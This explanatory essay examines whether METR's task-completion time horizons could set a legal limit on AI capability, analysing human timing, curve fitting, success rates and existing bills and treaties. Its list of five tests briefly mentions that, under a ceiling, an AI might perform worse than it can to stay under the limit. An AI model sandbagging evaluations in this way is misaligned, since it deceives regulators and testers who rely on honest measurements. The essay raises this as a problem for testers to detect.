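# Task-completion time horizons as a legal limit on AI capability

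## What is a time horizon, and why might a law use one to limit AI?

A time horizon measures what an AI system can do in minutes or hours of human work. Testers pay skilled people to complete a set of tasks, time them, and give the same tasks to an AI agent, which is a model running inside software that lets it use tools and take many steps in a row. Agents mostly succeed at tasks that people finish quickly and fail more often as the human time grows. A curve fitted to the results estimates the agent's chance of success at each human task length, and the time horizon is the length at which that chance equals a chosen level. At the 50% horizon, the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon requires more reliability and is several times shorter.

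Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and tested it on 170 tasks, nearly all from software work and machine-learning research. One of the shortest is a multiple-choice question that takes a person three seconds. It asks which of four files, with names such as "run.sh" and "run.txt", is a shell script. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, and finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine. Working out the rules for converting data between two formats from sample files, then writing a program to do it, takes 56 minutes. Speeding up a tool that replays stock trades takes eight hours, with the target of making it 30 times faster without losing any functions. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour should have roughly even odds of completing tasks as long as the data conversion,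 much better odds on the Wikipedia question and poor odds on the trading tool.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that MIT Technology Review has described METR's graph of these horizons as often misinterpreted. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a human, but people usually mistake it for how long the AI works. According to the questions and answers that accompany METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they often write code in one go and look fewer things up. Solving a thousand one-hour math problems in a row counts as doing a one-hour task a thousand times, not as doing a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split the work between them.

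The distinction matters to lawmakers because a cap on how many hours an AI may run unattended would be a different and perverse rule. It would restrict slow, weak systems the most, while a fast, capable system could finish its task within the limit.

### METR and the trouble with test scores

METR, short for Model Evaluation & Threat Research, is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems and informs the public about their capabilities and risks. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and it gives technical assistance to the European AI Office. The companies give it access to their models and free usage.

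Its researchers wanted a new measure because the existing ones kept becoming obsolete. AI developers usually report progress on benchmarks, which are scored sets of test problems. A benchmark saturates when the best models solve nearly everything in it, after which it can't be used to distinguish a good model from a better one. Kwa and colleagues complained that this happens faster and faster. They also objected that many benchmarks consist of artificial puzzles, and that their makers often pick problems because current models fail them, which skews any comparison with people. No common scale covered both GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent paragraph, and the systems of 2025. An outsider can also learn very little from a score of 71 percent about what a system could do in an office. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post*, a commentary on the paper, adds that forecasters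 can't predict how future models will score on tests hard enough to challenge them, because nobody has written those tests yet.

Kwa and colleagues considered governance from the start. They noted that many leading developers had committed to choosing safeguards according to measured capabilities, and such commitments need reliable measures. A company that misreads its own test may choose the wrong safeguard, but the stakes are much higher when a statute relies on the same test, because someone may go to prison.

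### Capability ceilings and the need for a line

A capability ceiling is a rule that forbids building or running AI whose measured ability exceeds a stated level. Its advocates fear that AI far more able than people could escape human control. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who introduced such a bill in the British parliament, told colleagues that no company, government or individual knows how to keep such a system under control, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Sobel also praised AI's promise for science and medicine. Anyone who holds both views needs a law that separates permitted systems from forbidden ones, and an authority that can tell in advance which is which.

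The best-known case for precision is *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* (2025) by Katalina Hernández, a corporate lawyer who moved into AI safety research. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly whatever a person can.) Hernández noticed that campaigners often define what they want to ban by its result, as any AI that could lead to human extinction. She argued that such a rule cannot trigger until the harm has happened, and after extinction nobody would be left to enforce it. Courts can tolerate vague categories elsewhere because society survives their errors, even tragic ones such as a judge mistaking manslaughter for murder.

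She expected an AGI ban to resemble the European Union's AI Act instead, with fines imposed after a product is on the market. Companies would then treat the fines as a business cost and follow the letter of the rule while defeating its purpose, much as multinationals legally avoid tax. She proposes strict liability, meaning liability without proof of intent or carelessness, triggered by some plain fact that comes before the catastrophe.

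The first step of this argument is too strong if taken literally. "Could lead to extinction" describes a potential, and laws often forbid things because of the harm they could cause. But this potential would be hard to prove. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court that a system that has harmed nobody could end humanity, and the defense could easily find an expert to deny it.

Hernández proposed arms control as a better model, because governments agreed on figures, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, instead of outlawing "weapons that might end humanity". The comparison is loose, because those figures are the International Atomic Energy Agency's "significant quantities", which its inspectors use to judge how much missing material would matter. Holding 7 kilograms of plutonium is not lawful merely because it is less than 8. The figures do have a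 basis in physics, since they approximate the amount needed to make a bomb, but one reader of the post pointed out that nobody knows the critical mass of an AI. Hernández suggested some capabilities that a law could prohibit, though only as illustrations: copying itself unaided, gathering resources at scale and deceiving systematically. Task length was not among them. She also warned that if specialists leave the definition to politicians, politicians will choose whatever is easiest to measure. She was thinking of computing power, but a limit in hours could deserve the same suspicion.

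In the most substantial comment, a reader compared her proposal with the former US ban on assault weapons, which precisely listed models and features. The reader thought the ban had largely failed because those features had little to do with how deadly a gun was, and equally powerful hunting rifles stayed legal. The reader argued that nuclear weapons were held back because leaders feared for their own children and were ready to use sanctions and air strikes. The reader concluded that a ban on superintelligence should list forbidden acts and include a catch-all for any new route to the same result. Another reader, who works in Japan, described a tax authority there that keeps its rules deliberately vague and punishes companies for breaking the spirit of the law.

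Hernández answered that the companies will tell their own lawyers to find a way around whatever governments sign. Her argument is the stronger one where ordinary regulators and courts enforce the law, though a statute could include both a number and a catch-all. The gun example is instead an argument against numbers that are exact but irrelevant.

### What bills and treaty drafts use now

No statute, bill or treaty draft published by early December 2026 appears to use a time horizon as its limit. Recent bills instead describe in words what they forbid. In the United States, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Their summary gives no test for either criterion, although a person who breaks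 the ban would face up to 20 years in prison. Sobel's bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted, covers systems that can seriously damage British security by neutralizing or circumventing the authorities, as Pinsent Masons reports.

Treaty drafters have mostly chosen to limit computing power. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a moratorium above one threshold and regulation above another, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) also recommended a compute threshold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, drafted an agreement that sets thresholds for the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, according to MIRI's *Summary*. *Article II*, a related text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines superintelligence by outcome, as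 AI that could plan and execute the destruction of humanity. It also presumes that anyone who develops AI without authorization and beyond the treaty's separate limits is trying to build superintelligence, so in practice the treaty relies on those measurable limits.

This leaves bills that identify the danger but provide no way to measure it, and treaties that measure an input to AI rather than its ability. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds the same measurement problem in a proposed US framework. The framework depends on evaluations, such as those for loss of control, that have no agreed method, and it leaves a federal center to develop the methods later with the companies being tested.

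### Why hours look attractive

A time horizon could fill that gap because it measures ability as a number, in units of human time that voters and judges already understand. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called human time the most useful framework for making benchmark results intuitive, though Cotra works at METR and is not a neutral source. A parliament could sensibly debate whether to allow AI that does a month of an engineer's work, but it would struggle to debate a figure with 26 zeros.

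Time horizons also have no upper limit, because there is always a longer task, whereas a test score stops at 100 percent. But any actual test has a limited supply of tasks, and METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours had become unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) has since updated the measurements and added much longer tasks. The tests need regular rebuilding to keep measuring longer horizons.

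The same scale also covers very different models. Kwa and colleagues put GPT-2 at two seconds and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, at 110 minutes. The trend between such points is fairly steady, and Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that it has brought the best models to about a working week. An authority can use such a trend to look ahead. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it extended the trend by six months to estimate the longest time horizon OpenAI might reach, then asked whether a model that capable could pose the threats it was considering. A regulator enforcing a ceiling would have to reason in much the same way.

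Statisticians and philosophers of measurement have criticized the scale itself. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. Gregory Lewis goes further in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* (2026), arguing that benchmark data can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. This matters less for a legal limit than for a forecast, because a limit only has to sort models into those above it and those below it, and Lewis grants that the ordering roughly works. But uneven steps make it hard to set the limit a safe distance below the dangerous level, because "half the dangerous level" has no fixed meaning.

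### Five tests for a legal yardstick

Time horizons are an appealing way to measure AI capability, but that does not make them usable in law. The disputes over bans and treaties suggest five questions to ask about any measure used to set a legal limit on capability.

1. Can testers measure it in time to act? METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and it can only evaluate one that exists. A ban on building has to stop a developer earlier than that, on the strength of a forecast.
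2. Do different testers get the same answer? If the limit is 40 hours, the company's laboratory finds 30 and the government's finds 60, a court has nothing firm to enforce.
3. Does it keep its meaning over the years? Eight kilograms of plutonium is as dangerous now as it was in 1970. The drafters of *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* included an article on lowering their thresholds, because better algorithms make AI systems more powerful.
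4. Is it hard to game? Developers normally want high scores, so testers have learned to look for exaggeration. Under a ceiling a developer gains from a low score, and testers have to catch an AI that does worse than it could.
5. Does it track the danger? This is the test that the assault weapons ban failed, at least in the eyes of Hernández's critic. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, while the bills are about AI that could overpower governments. Somebody has to show that skill at long tasks of the one sort goes along with the power to do the other.

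## How are tasks timed, and how sound are the human times?

Every time horizon depends on a list of how long tasks take humans. If a task is listed at four hours but takes two, an AI that solves it gets credit for a task twice as long as the one it did. A court applying a 40-hour limit would want to know how those times were obtained.

METR calls the people it times "baseliners". For most tasks, they are contractors who work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. A baseliner generally gets the same instructions and tools as the AI agent and works in the same computing environment. METR records the screen and audio to check for cheating, such as using forbidden AI tools. METR says it asks baseliners to finish as quickly as possible. Kwa and colleagues report that it also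 pays bonuses for succeeding and for beating other baseliners' times.

Two groups of tasks needed a different procedure. METR's own employees did the tasks that take a few seconds, using a purpose-built web app, because the ordinary setup can add tens of seconds of overhead, far more than a two-second question takes to answer. They were timed only while they read the question and chose an answer. The second group was seven long research-engineering tasks that nobody timed to completion. Baseliners had eight hours to get the best score they could, and METR set the pass mark for AI agents at the average score of those who had worked for seven to nine hours. It counted each of these tasks as eight hours long. METR also let these baseliners use AI tools, so the pass mark may be higher than unaided people would have set.

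Kwa and colleagues gathered over 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, and watched 50 of the recordings to see how people spent the time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, baseliners spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer, so a "ten-minute task" may contain less than three minutes of actual work. This overhead distorts the ratings of short tasks but would hardly matter at a limit of 40 hours, though other problems get worse as tasks get longer.

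### From several times to one

Typically about four people attempt each task, as Fithian reports. METR drops the attempts that failed and takes the geometric mean of the rest, which means multiplying the *n* successful times together and taking the *n*th root:

$$t = (t_1 \times t_2 \times \cdots \times t_n)^{1/n}$$

A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who finished it. If two people finish a task in one hour, a third needs eight hours, and a fourth gives up after three, the fourth person's time is left out. The other three times multiply to 1 × 1 × 8 = 8, and the cube root of 8 is 2, so this is a two-hour task. The ordinary average would be 3 hours and 20 minutes, because the slow person's time would weigh more. Completion times tend to differ by ratios, with a few people taking several times as long as the rest, and in a geometric mean someone twice as slow exactly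 offsets someone twice as fast. Kwa and colleagues found that the geometric mean also predicts AI success better than the ordinary average does.

With so few attempts, luck greatly affects a task's recorded time. If the slow person in the example had spotted the trick early and finished in an hour, the task would have been recorded as a one-hour task.

Dropping the failures is harder to defend. Kwa and colleagues did so partly because estimating how people's chance of success on each task grows with time spent would have taken many more attempts than they could collect. They also argued that people often fail for reasons that don't apply to an AI. Some baseliners lacked the right expertise, and others apparently got bored or were interrupted. The pay also encouraged failures, because stuck contractors could earn more by guessing or giving up and moving on to an easier task. Of about 460 attempts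 at the main body of tasks, 286 succeeded.

But some people surely failed because the task was hard, and in those cases the successful times make the task look easier than it is. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this and are less confident in their ratings of the longer tasks, where often fewer than half of the people timed succeeded. They expect those ratings may be too low. If an AI solves a task whose rating is too low, its estimated time horizon will be too short.

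Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the human baseliners, using the same method as for AI agents. It was about an hour and a half, although METR was willing to pay for up to eight hours on a task. They think the pay scheme made this figure artificially low, and they are probably right, at least in part. The figure would still be awkward in court if a statute limited AI to 40 hours of human work, because the humans themselves scored only an hour and a half on the same scale.

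### Contractors and maintainers

Another error runs in the opposite direction. The baseliners are skilled but new to each task, and METR says its times probably overestimate how long an expert would need. It suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the project has what METR calls context, which is useful knowledge missing from the task description. For example, someone who maintains a piece of software may remember a similar bug from last year and go straight to the cause.

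Kwa and colleagues compared maintainers with contractors on METR's own code. They recorded how long maintainers needed for five recent issues (requests to fix or improve something), gave the same issues to contractors, and had maintainers grade the results. On the four pieces of work with times for both groups, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. Three of these took a maintainer 5 minutes each, and the contractors needed 69, 81 and 93 minutes. The fourth took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's version still needed changes before anyone could use it.

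They then gave the issues to three AI models from 2024. The models did worse than the maintainers' times would suggest, but about as well as the contractors' times would suggest. The easiest issue for the maintainers, writing simple comments in ten files, took them less than five minutes. The AI agents did not complete it in about 30 attempts. That would be surprising for a five-minute task, but not for a task of an hour and a half, given what those models could do.

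There is a case for using contractors' times, because an AI new to a code base is in much the same position as a contractor. But contractors got stuck because they did not know the tools and techniques in the code, while the models knew those and struggled instead with the larger context of a real project.

The evidence is limited to four short tasks in one code base, and the ratio probably shrinks on longer projects, because a newcomer has to learn the code only once. If the ratio did hold, a limit of 40 contractor hours would equal between two and eight hours of a maintainer's work. A legislator who hears "40 hours of an engineer's work" is likely to imagine someone who knows the job, so the limit would be much stricter than it sounds. A statute that sets a limit in hours would therefore have to specify whose working time it counts.

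### Long tasks that nobody timed

All of this concerns tasks that people attempted under test conditions. In January 2026, METR introduced TH1.1, an expanded version of its original task suite, TH1, with 228 tasks. Fithian reports that METR had no usable human times for 29 percent of these tasks, often because too few people had succeeded, and used an expert's figure instead.

The gap is much wider among long tasks, which matter most for a ceiling. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* states that people were timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, compared with 6 of 14 in TH1.

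The other ratings are estimates. Some come from experts who judged how long the work would take. Others come from comparison with similar tasks that people had completed, or from quality checks, in which someone worked through the task to check that it worked but did not follow the strict rules for baseliners. METR also changed the human times of 26 tasks between the two versions. Such corrections are normal in research, but under a ceiling each one could move a model across the legal limit, and companies would have strong reason to contest it.

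Long tasks go untimed largely because timing them is expensive. Having two people attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work, more than all the timing in the original study. If half of the attempts failed, as often happens on long tasks, METR would have to pay for about twice as many attempts to get the same number of usable times. It would also have to find specialists who can spare a week for a test.

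The problem has grown with TH2, the November 2026 suite to which Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks. According to Faisal, most of its human times are estimates. If a parliament set its limit near the present frontier of about a working week, it would be relying largely on estimated times, not measured ones.

An engineer who has run many projects may estimate a week's work fairly well, but nobody can tell how good these task estimates are without timing more people on long tasks, which METR has struggled to afford. Cotra described many of the long tasks in the earlier suite as having "guesstimated" times, and gave this as one reason not to take literally METR's estimate of a 12-hour horizon for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The confidence interval for that model, the range of values that the data leave plausible, ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. This range does not account for errors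 in the human times, because METR calculates its intervals by resampling only the tasks and the AI's attempts at them.

### What a timing error does to a limit

ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, noted that METR treats each task's human time as if it were known exactly. The writer's reanalysis from late November 2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, instead allowed for uncertainty from the small number of attempts, the failures that METR ignores, and the tasks on which no human succeeded. It then calculated how this uncertainty affects the horizons of individual models and the doubling time, which is how long it takes for the longest horizon among current models to double. AI wrote practically all of the code, which is public, so anyone can check it.

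The doubling time hardly changed. It moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less stable:

- Including the uncertainty in the human times made the confidence intervals 14 percent wider.
- Taking the failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3, up or down.

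The first effect is small because random errors largely cancel out, as when METR rates one task too long and the next too short. A systematic error pushes every task's time in the same direction, so adding more tasks doesn't reduce it. The factor of 2.3 illustrates what an error of that size would do, but ErnestScribbler did not show that METR had made one. The experiment with the maintainers suggests that an error of that size is plausible, since choosing a different kind of worker changed the times by much more.

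If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, correcting them doesn't change the doubling time. Suppose that three successive models have horizons of 10, 20 and 40 hours, and METR then discovers that every task takes people half as long as it had thought. The horizons fall to 5, 10 and 20 hours, but each is still twice the one before. But if the law forbids horizons above 30 hours, the third model, which was illegal, becomes legal.

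How the tester handles failed attempts could decide a case in the same way. If the limit were 40 hours and METR measured a model at 30, counting the failures would raise the estimate to between 38 and 44 hours, so the model could be legal or illegal depending on the treatment of contractors who gave up. An error of a factor of 2.3 would mean the true figure could be anywhere from 13 to 69 hours. The company would argue for the lower number and could cite METR's published practice, while the prosecution could cite METR's admission that ignoring failures makes long tasks look too short.

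Forecasters can tolerate errors of this kind. In one example, Kwa and colleagues projected when AI would reach a one-month horizon, starting from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1. If the true horizons were half as long as measured, the date would be about seven months later. If the doubling time were twice as long, it would be almost five years later. It therefore made sense for METR to concentrate on the trend and accept some error in the level. At the recent pace, which Faisal gives as one doubling every 3.6 months, even a factor of 2.3 amounts to only about four months of progress, which is a small error in a forecast. But the same factor could determine whether a developer on trial for exceeding the limit is convicted or acquitted.

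A law could avoid some of this trouble by forbidding any model with a longer horizon than a named model. If testers ran both models on the same tasks and used the same human times, a systematic error would affect both and mostly cancel out. But the law would no longer state its limit in human hours, which a voter could understand, and that was much of the appeal of using time horizons.

### An error that grows with the task

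The trend holds only if the timing errors are about as large for short tasks as for long ones. They apparently were not when Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of software problems. Reviewers had estimated how long each problem would take an engineer with a few hours' experience of the code. For the easiest problems, these estimates were lower than the times METR's contractors took, which made the weaker models look worse than they were and later progress look faster. The doubling time was around 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks over a similar period. Kwa and colleagues suggest the low estimates as a possible reason for the gap, but did not establish how much of it they explain.

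ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger baseliners may have worked on the harder tasks in METR's data. This could change the doubling time, but the available data aren't enough to test it. Suppose a typical baseliner would need 2 hours for an easy task and 32 for a hard one, but the only person to finish the hard one is twice as fast and takes 16. An AI that progresses from the easy task to the hard one would be credited with three doublings instead of four. If this took a year, the measured doubling time would be four months, when the true one is three. The most capable models would also have longer horizons than measured, and a ceiling would let through some of the systems it was meant to stop.

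METR's pay scheme makes this plausible even if nobody deliberately gave the hard tasks to the best people. The scheme encouraged contractors to abandon tasks they were struggling with, and METR counts only the people who finish, so the times for hard tasks probably come from stronger contractors than average. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

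## How is a time horizon calculated, and what does the choice of success rate change?

METR reads a time horizon off a fitted curve at a chosen success rate, and the horizon depends heavily on that rate. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of more than two hours at a 50 percent success rate but only 25 minutes at 80 percent. A law that capped AI at a one-hour horizon would have forbidden GPT-5 if it used the 50 percent rate but allowed it at 80 percent.

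### From test runs to a curve

An agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so METR runs it several times on each task. Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs per task, and METR later used six. Each run starts from scratch and has limits on time and on how much text the model may process. Reviewers then look for runs in which the agent cheated and rescore them. Every run is scored as a pass or a fail. If a task produces a graded score, METR converts it using a pass mark meant to represent human performance, and a score just below the mark counts as a fail.

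Many of the tasks closely resemble one another, and METR groups these into families. TH1.1 has 228 tasks in 79 families of 1 to 20 tasks each. If every task counted equally, an agent that was unusually good at one large family would get an inflated horizon. METR therefore weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size. In a family of 16, each task gets a weight of a quarter, so the whole family counts as much as four standalone tasks.

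METR then fits a success curve to each agent's results:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here *p* is the agent's chance of completing a task, and *t* is the time a human takes to do it, in minutes. The base-2 logarithm counts doublings, so the logarithm of 8 is 3 because doubling 1 three times gives 8. The constant *e* is about 2.718. The agent's 50% horizon, in minutes, is *h*, and *b* is how steeply its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A computer searches for the values of *h* and *b* that make the observed passes and failures most probable.

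When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel out and *p* is one half. Each doubling of the task's length then multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the same factor. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any other success rate:

$$t_p = h \times 2^{-\ln(p/(1-p))/b}$$

METR therefore takes the 80% horizon from the same curve as the 50% horizon, rather than measuring it separately, and that curve has only two adjustable numbers. Thomas Kwa, the original paper's lead author, warns in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026) that if a model gets better at tasks so long that it usually fails them, the fitted curve can become shallower and the model's 80% horizon can fall. METR prefers 50% as its main success rate because that point is the easiest to estimate reliably.

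METR calculates the confidence interval by bootstrapping, which estimates how much the horizon would change with a different sample of tasks. METR can't afford to build a second suite, so it resamples the one it has. A computer draws task families at random, returning each to the pool after drawing it, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. It does the same with the tasks in each family and the runs of each task, then fits the curve again. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times. The 95 percent confidence interval is the range left after discarding the lowest and highest 2.5 percent of the resulting horizons.

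The confidence intervals around time horizons are wide. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa admitted having no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. If the legal limit had been six hours, nobody could have said with confidence whether the model complied.

Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than individual estimates, because a suite with easy tasks raises every model's estimated time horizon. Even so, Kwa thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new model's time horizon is 10 or 20 percent longer than the previous best.

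### GPT-5 as a worked example

GPT-5, released in August 2025, is long out of date but makes a convenient example. METR's report gave it a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdko, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*, LessWrong). The 50% horizon is about 5.5 times as long as the 80% horizon, a difference of 2.45 doublings. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Dividing 1.39 by 2.45 gives a steepness *b* of about 0.57.

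Given *h* and *b*, the formula gives GPT-5's chance of completing a task of any length. The chance is about 66 percent for a one-hour task and 26 percent for an eight-hour task. A model with a two-hour horizon therefore completes some longer tasks, but fewer than half of them.

Extending the same curve to a 99% success rate gives a horizon of roughly half a minute. The odds of success are then 99 to 1, and dividing their natural logarithm, 4.6, by 0.57 gives about eight doublings, so 137 minutes is halved eight times. This only illustrates the formula, since METR has published no 99% horizon for GPT-5 or any other model. The result is also doubtful because tasks under a minute mostly test whether the agent knows something a programmer would know. Kwa and colleagues found a jump in success rates between these tasks and the longer ones, which a single smooth curve cannot reproduce.

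### A constant chance of failure

Why should an AI that can do an eight-hour task struggle with a 16-hour one, if the longer task is just two shorter ones in a row? Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested a very simple answer. Suppose a task is a long chain of steps, and failing at any step ruins the whole. If the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, its success rate declines with task length in the same way that a radioactive substance decays:

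$$p = \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{t/h}$$

The 50% horizon *h* is then the agent's half-life. An agent with a 50 percent chance of completing one day's work has a 25 percent chance of completing two days' work. For GPT-5, this would mean about a 0.5 percent chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human.

In this model, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Adding another nine to the success rate, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten. The table compares the two formulas for GPT-5. The figures of 137 and 25 minutes come from METR's results, and the others are calculated from the formulas.

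| Success rate | METR's success curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5 hours | 5.3 hours |
| 50% | 137 minutes | 137 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 99% | half a minute | 2 minutes |

The two formulas differ by a factor of four at a 99% success rate and by more than two at 20%. Ord compared them by eye on METR's charts for six agents. The constant failure rate fitted some agents better and others worse, and did about as well overall with one adjustable number instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes. That is a ratio of a quarter, whereas a constant failure rate implies a third. Ord considered this close enough given the noise. But Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons,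 and GPT-5's was five and a half times shorter, so all of these results put the 80% horizon below what a constant failure rate implies.

METR's human testers did not fit the pattern. They succeeded about half the time at the 1.5-hour mark. If their failure rate were constant, their success rate would be about 6 percent at 12 hours, but it was still above 20 percent. Ord thought people might be better at recovering from their own mistakes, but added that the chart pooled people of different ability, which could produce the same effect.

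Later work challenged Ord's model, which assumed a constant failure rate, and then challenged the evidence against that model. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, in which a shape value of 1 means a constant failure rate and a lower value means a rate that falls as the work goes on. The best AI models scored between 0.6 and 0.9, and humans scored about 0.37. Ord then gave up the constant rate and concluded that an agent's failure rate declines during a task.

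Zhao showed that success curves can't establish whether an agent's failure rate changes as it works on a task. For example, an agent might have a 5 percent chance of failing each minute on the harder half of tasks and a 0.1 percent chance on the easier half. It would complete about 49 percent of one-hour tasks, because it would fail nearly all the hard ones, and about 44 percent of two-hour tasks. The agent would seem to become more dependable after the first hour, although its failure rate on each task never changed. With the right mixture of tasks, a falling, constant or rising failure rate can produce the same success curve.

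Zhao also tested whether a long task behaves like several short ones joined together. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, worked through chains of simple arithmetic in which each step used the previous result. It got every step of a 24-step chain right in 697 of 800 runs, but when the same 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step chain, it got them all right in 573. A second model showed a larger drop. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions, and toy arithmetic with small models may be weak evidence about software projects. But the result undermines the idea that only the number of steps matters, because the same steps became harder inside a longer task.

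The choice of formula hardly matters for ranking models. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied both formulas to a set of mathematical programming puzzles and found that they produced very similar rankings. A court that needed a 99% horizon would find it harder to settle on a figure, because the result depends on a theory of failure that its inventor has abandoned.

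### Why METR publishes no 99% horizon

METR would need far more tasks to measure a 99% horizon. Kwa estimates that it would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, and TH1.1 has fewer than 300 for the entire range from one second to 30 hours. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time fails only about three tasks in 300, so with fewer tasks there would be almost no failures to count. The tasks must be diverse because a narrow set could miss the kind of problem that makes the agent fail in actual use.

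The tasks used to measure a 99% horizon must also be nearly flawless. If 2 percent of the tasks at every length were broken, perhaps because the scoring program rejects the right answer, even a perfect AI would score only 98 percent. Its 99% horizon would be zero, and so would every other model's. The same faults would barely change a 50% horizon. METR adds that the tasks would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time. It expects the true 99% horizons to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons, but it hasn't measured them.

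Even the 80% horizon is disputed among statisticians. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argued that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. Tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, so Moss distinguished between a task of average difficulty for its length and one picked at random. The hard tasks lower the average success rate more than the easy ones raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, while Moss estimated 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty and less than one minute for tasks picked at random.

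Kwa replied that METR fits its curve to all the tasks at each length, including the hard ones, so its figure is already closer to the random-task version. Moss admitted being wrong to say that METR's figures describe tasks of average difficulty, but did not accept that they describe random tasks. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. Barry suspected that Moss's figures were low because Moss had treated rough estimates of human times as real measurements. One analysis put the 80% horizon at a tenth of METR's figure and another put it at double, so it is a poor basis for a criminal law unless the statute also prescribes the method.

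### Retries, reliability and the purpose of the law

Requiring a higher success rate makes a ceiling looser, though a legislator might assume the opposite. A model's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon, so the same limit in hours lets stronger models through. If a model's success rate fell with task length as steeply as GPT-5's, and its 80% horizon were exactly eight hours, its 50% horizon would be about 44 hours. Ord calculated that at the earlier pace of one doubling every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. At the recent pace of 3.6 months per doubling, the delay would still be nearly two years.

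A low success rate makes sense if the law is meant to prevent attacks. Someone using AI to break into computer networks can try again after a failure and can usually tell when an attempt has worked, so one success in five may be enough. By that standard, GPT-5's horizon would have been between 5 and 12 hours, well above its headline figure of two hours.

Retrying a task helps less than it would if each attempt were independent. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours and found that it always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps only with the mixed tasks, so six attempts would raise the share of tasks it solves from about half to about two thirds. If GPT-5 instead had an independent 50 percent chance on every attempt at a two-hour task, six attempts would succeed at least once 98 percent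 of the time. Fithian reports the same pattern across METR's data, where 83 percent of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60 percent expected from independent runs.

An attacker can still get around this. An AI that fails a task six times in a row may succeed on the seventh attempt, and someone who can make a hundred attempts will usually complete a task with a 5 percent success rate. Attackers also rarely need to complete one particular task. If a third of the targets are of a kind the AI always succeeds against, they can choose those.

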